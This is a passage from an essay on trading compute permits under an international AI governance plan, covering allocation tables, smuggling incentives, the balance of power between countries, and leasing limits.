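| Between companies in the same country | 13, 7, 10 | $9 million, $9 million, nothing | $9 million |
| Between governments only | 13, 13, 4 | $9 million, $3 million, $6 million | $27 million |
| Between all companies | 16, 10, 4 | $6 million each | $36 million |

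Trade within X makes permits worth $9 million there, while C's last permits are worth almost nothing in Y. A smuggler could profit from the difference, as refrigerant smugglers did from the gap between prices inside and outside Europe. If only governments trade, less of the gap is between countries and more is between A and B. X can then deal with the temptation to cheat more easily, because both companies are under its laws. In a different example, with the keenest buyer and the most willing seller in the same country, domestic trade would produce a larger share of the gains.

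The petrol plan similarly divided coupons among the states, according to past use, so that each would bear an equal share of the shortage. But anyone could sell a coupon, so the division mostly decided which states' residents would be paid, not where people would drive. If compute permits could be sold across borders just as freely, dividing them among countries would mostly decide who got paid.

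Letting permits cross borders might help the negotiations over Plan A. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, expects the cap on robots to be the hardest part of the deal, but compute would be hard to divide too, and trade would let a country that received too little buy more later. But the United States and China would be dividing military and economic power as well as money, and neither would want the other to be able to buy a lead. China has little reason to object to trade among American companies, which leaves the American total unchanged, but a sale from a Chinese company to an American one changes the balance between the countries, even if both companies benefit.

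According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would give middle powers a share of compute in return for joining, and the scenario's ten or so well-supplied companies are expected to be spread over three to six countries. If those countries could sell their shares, some probably would, as C does. They would gain money, but the world would lose some of the independent developers that the shares were meant to support. Forbidding sales would keep the compute in those countries, but a country without a capable developer might leave it idle.

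Domestic trade seems safer to allow freely than international trade, provided that each country has several developers and limits how much of the quota any one of them may hold. A country with a single large developer gains nothing from domestic trade and would need to trade with other countries.

Governments could allow some international trade without giving up the balance entirely. They could require approval for each transfer, limit trade to a tenth of a country's cap, or permit only one-year leases. They could also require that leased compute stay in the seller's country. An American company would then rent time in a Brazilian data centre, and Brazil could cut it off if the agreement broke down. This would prevent further training runs there, but the company would keep any finished model it had already sent home.
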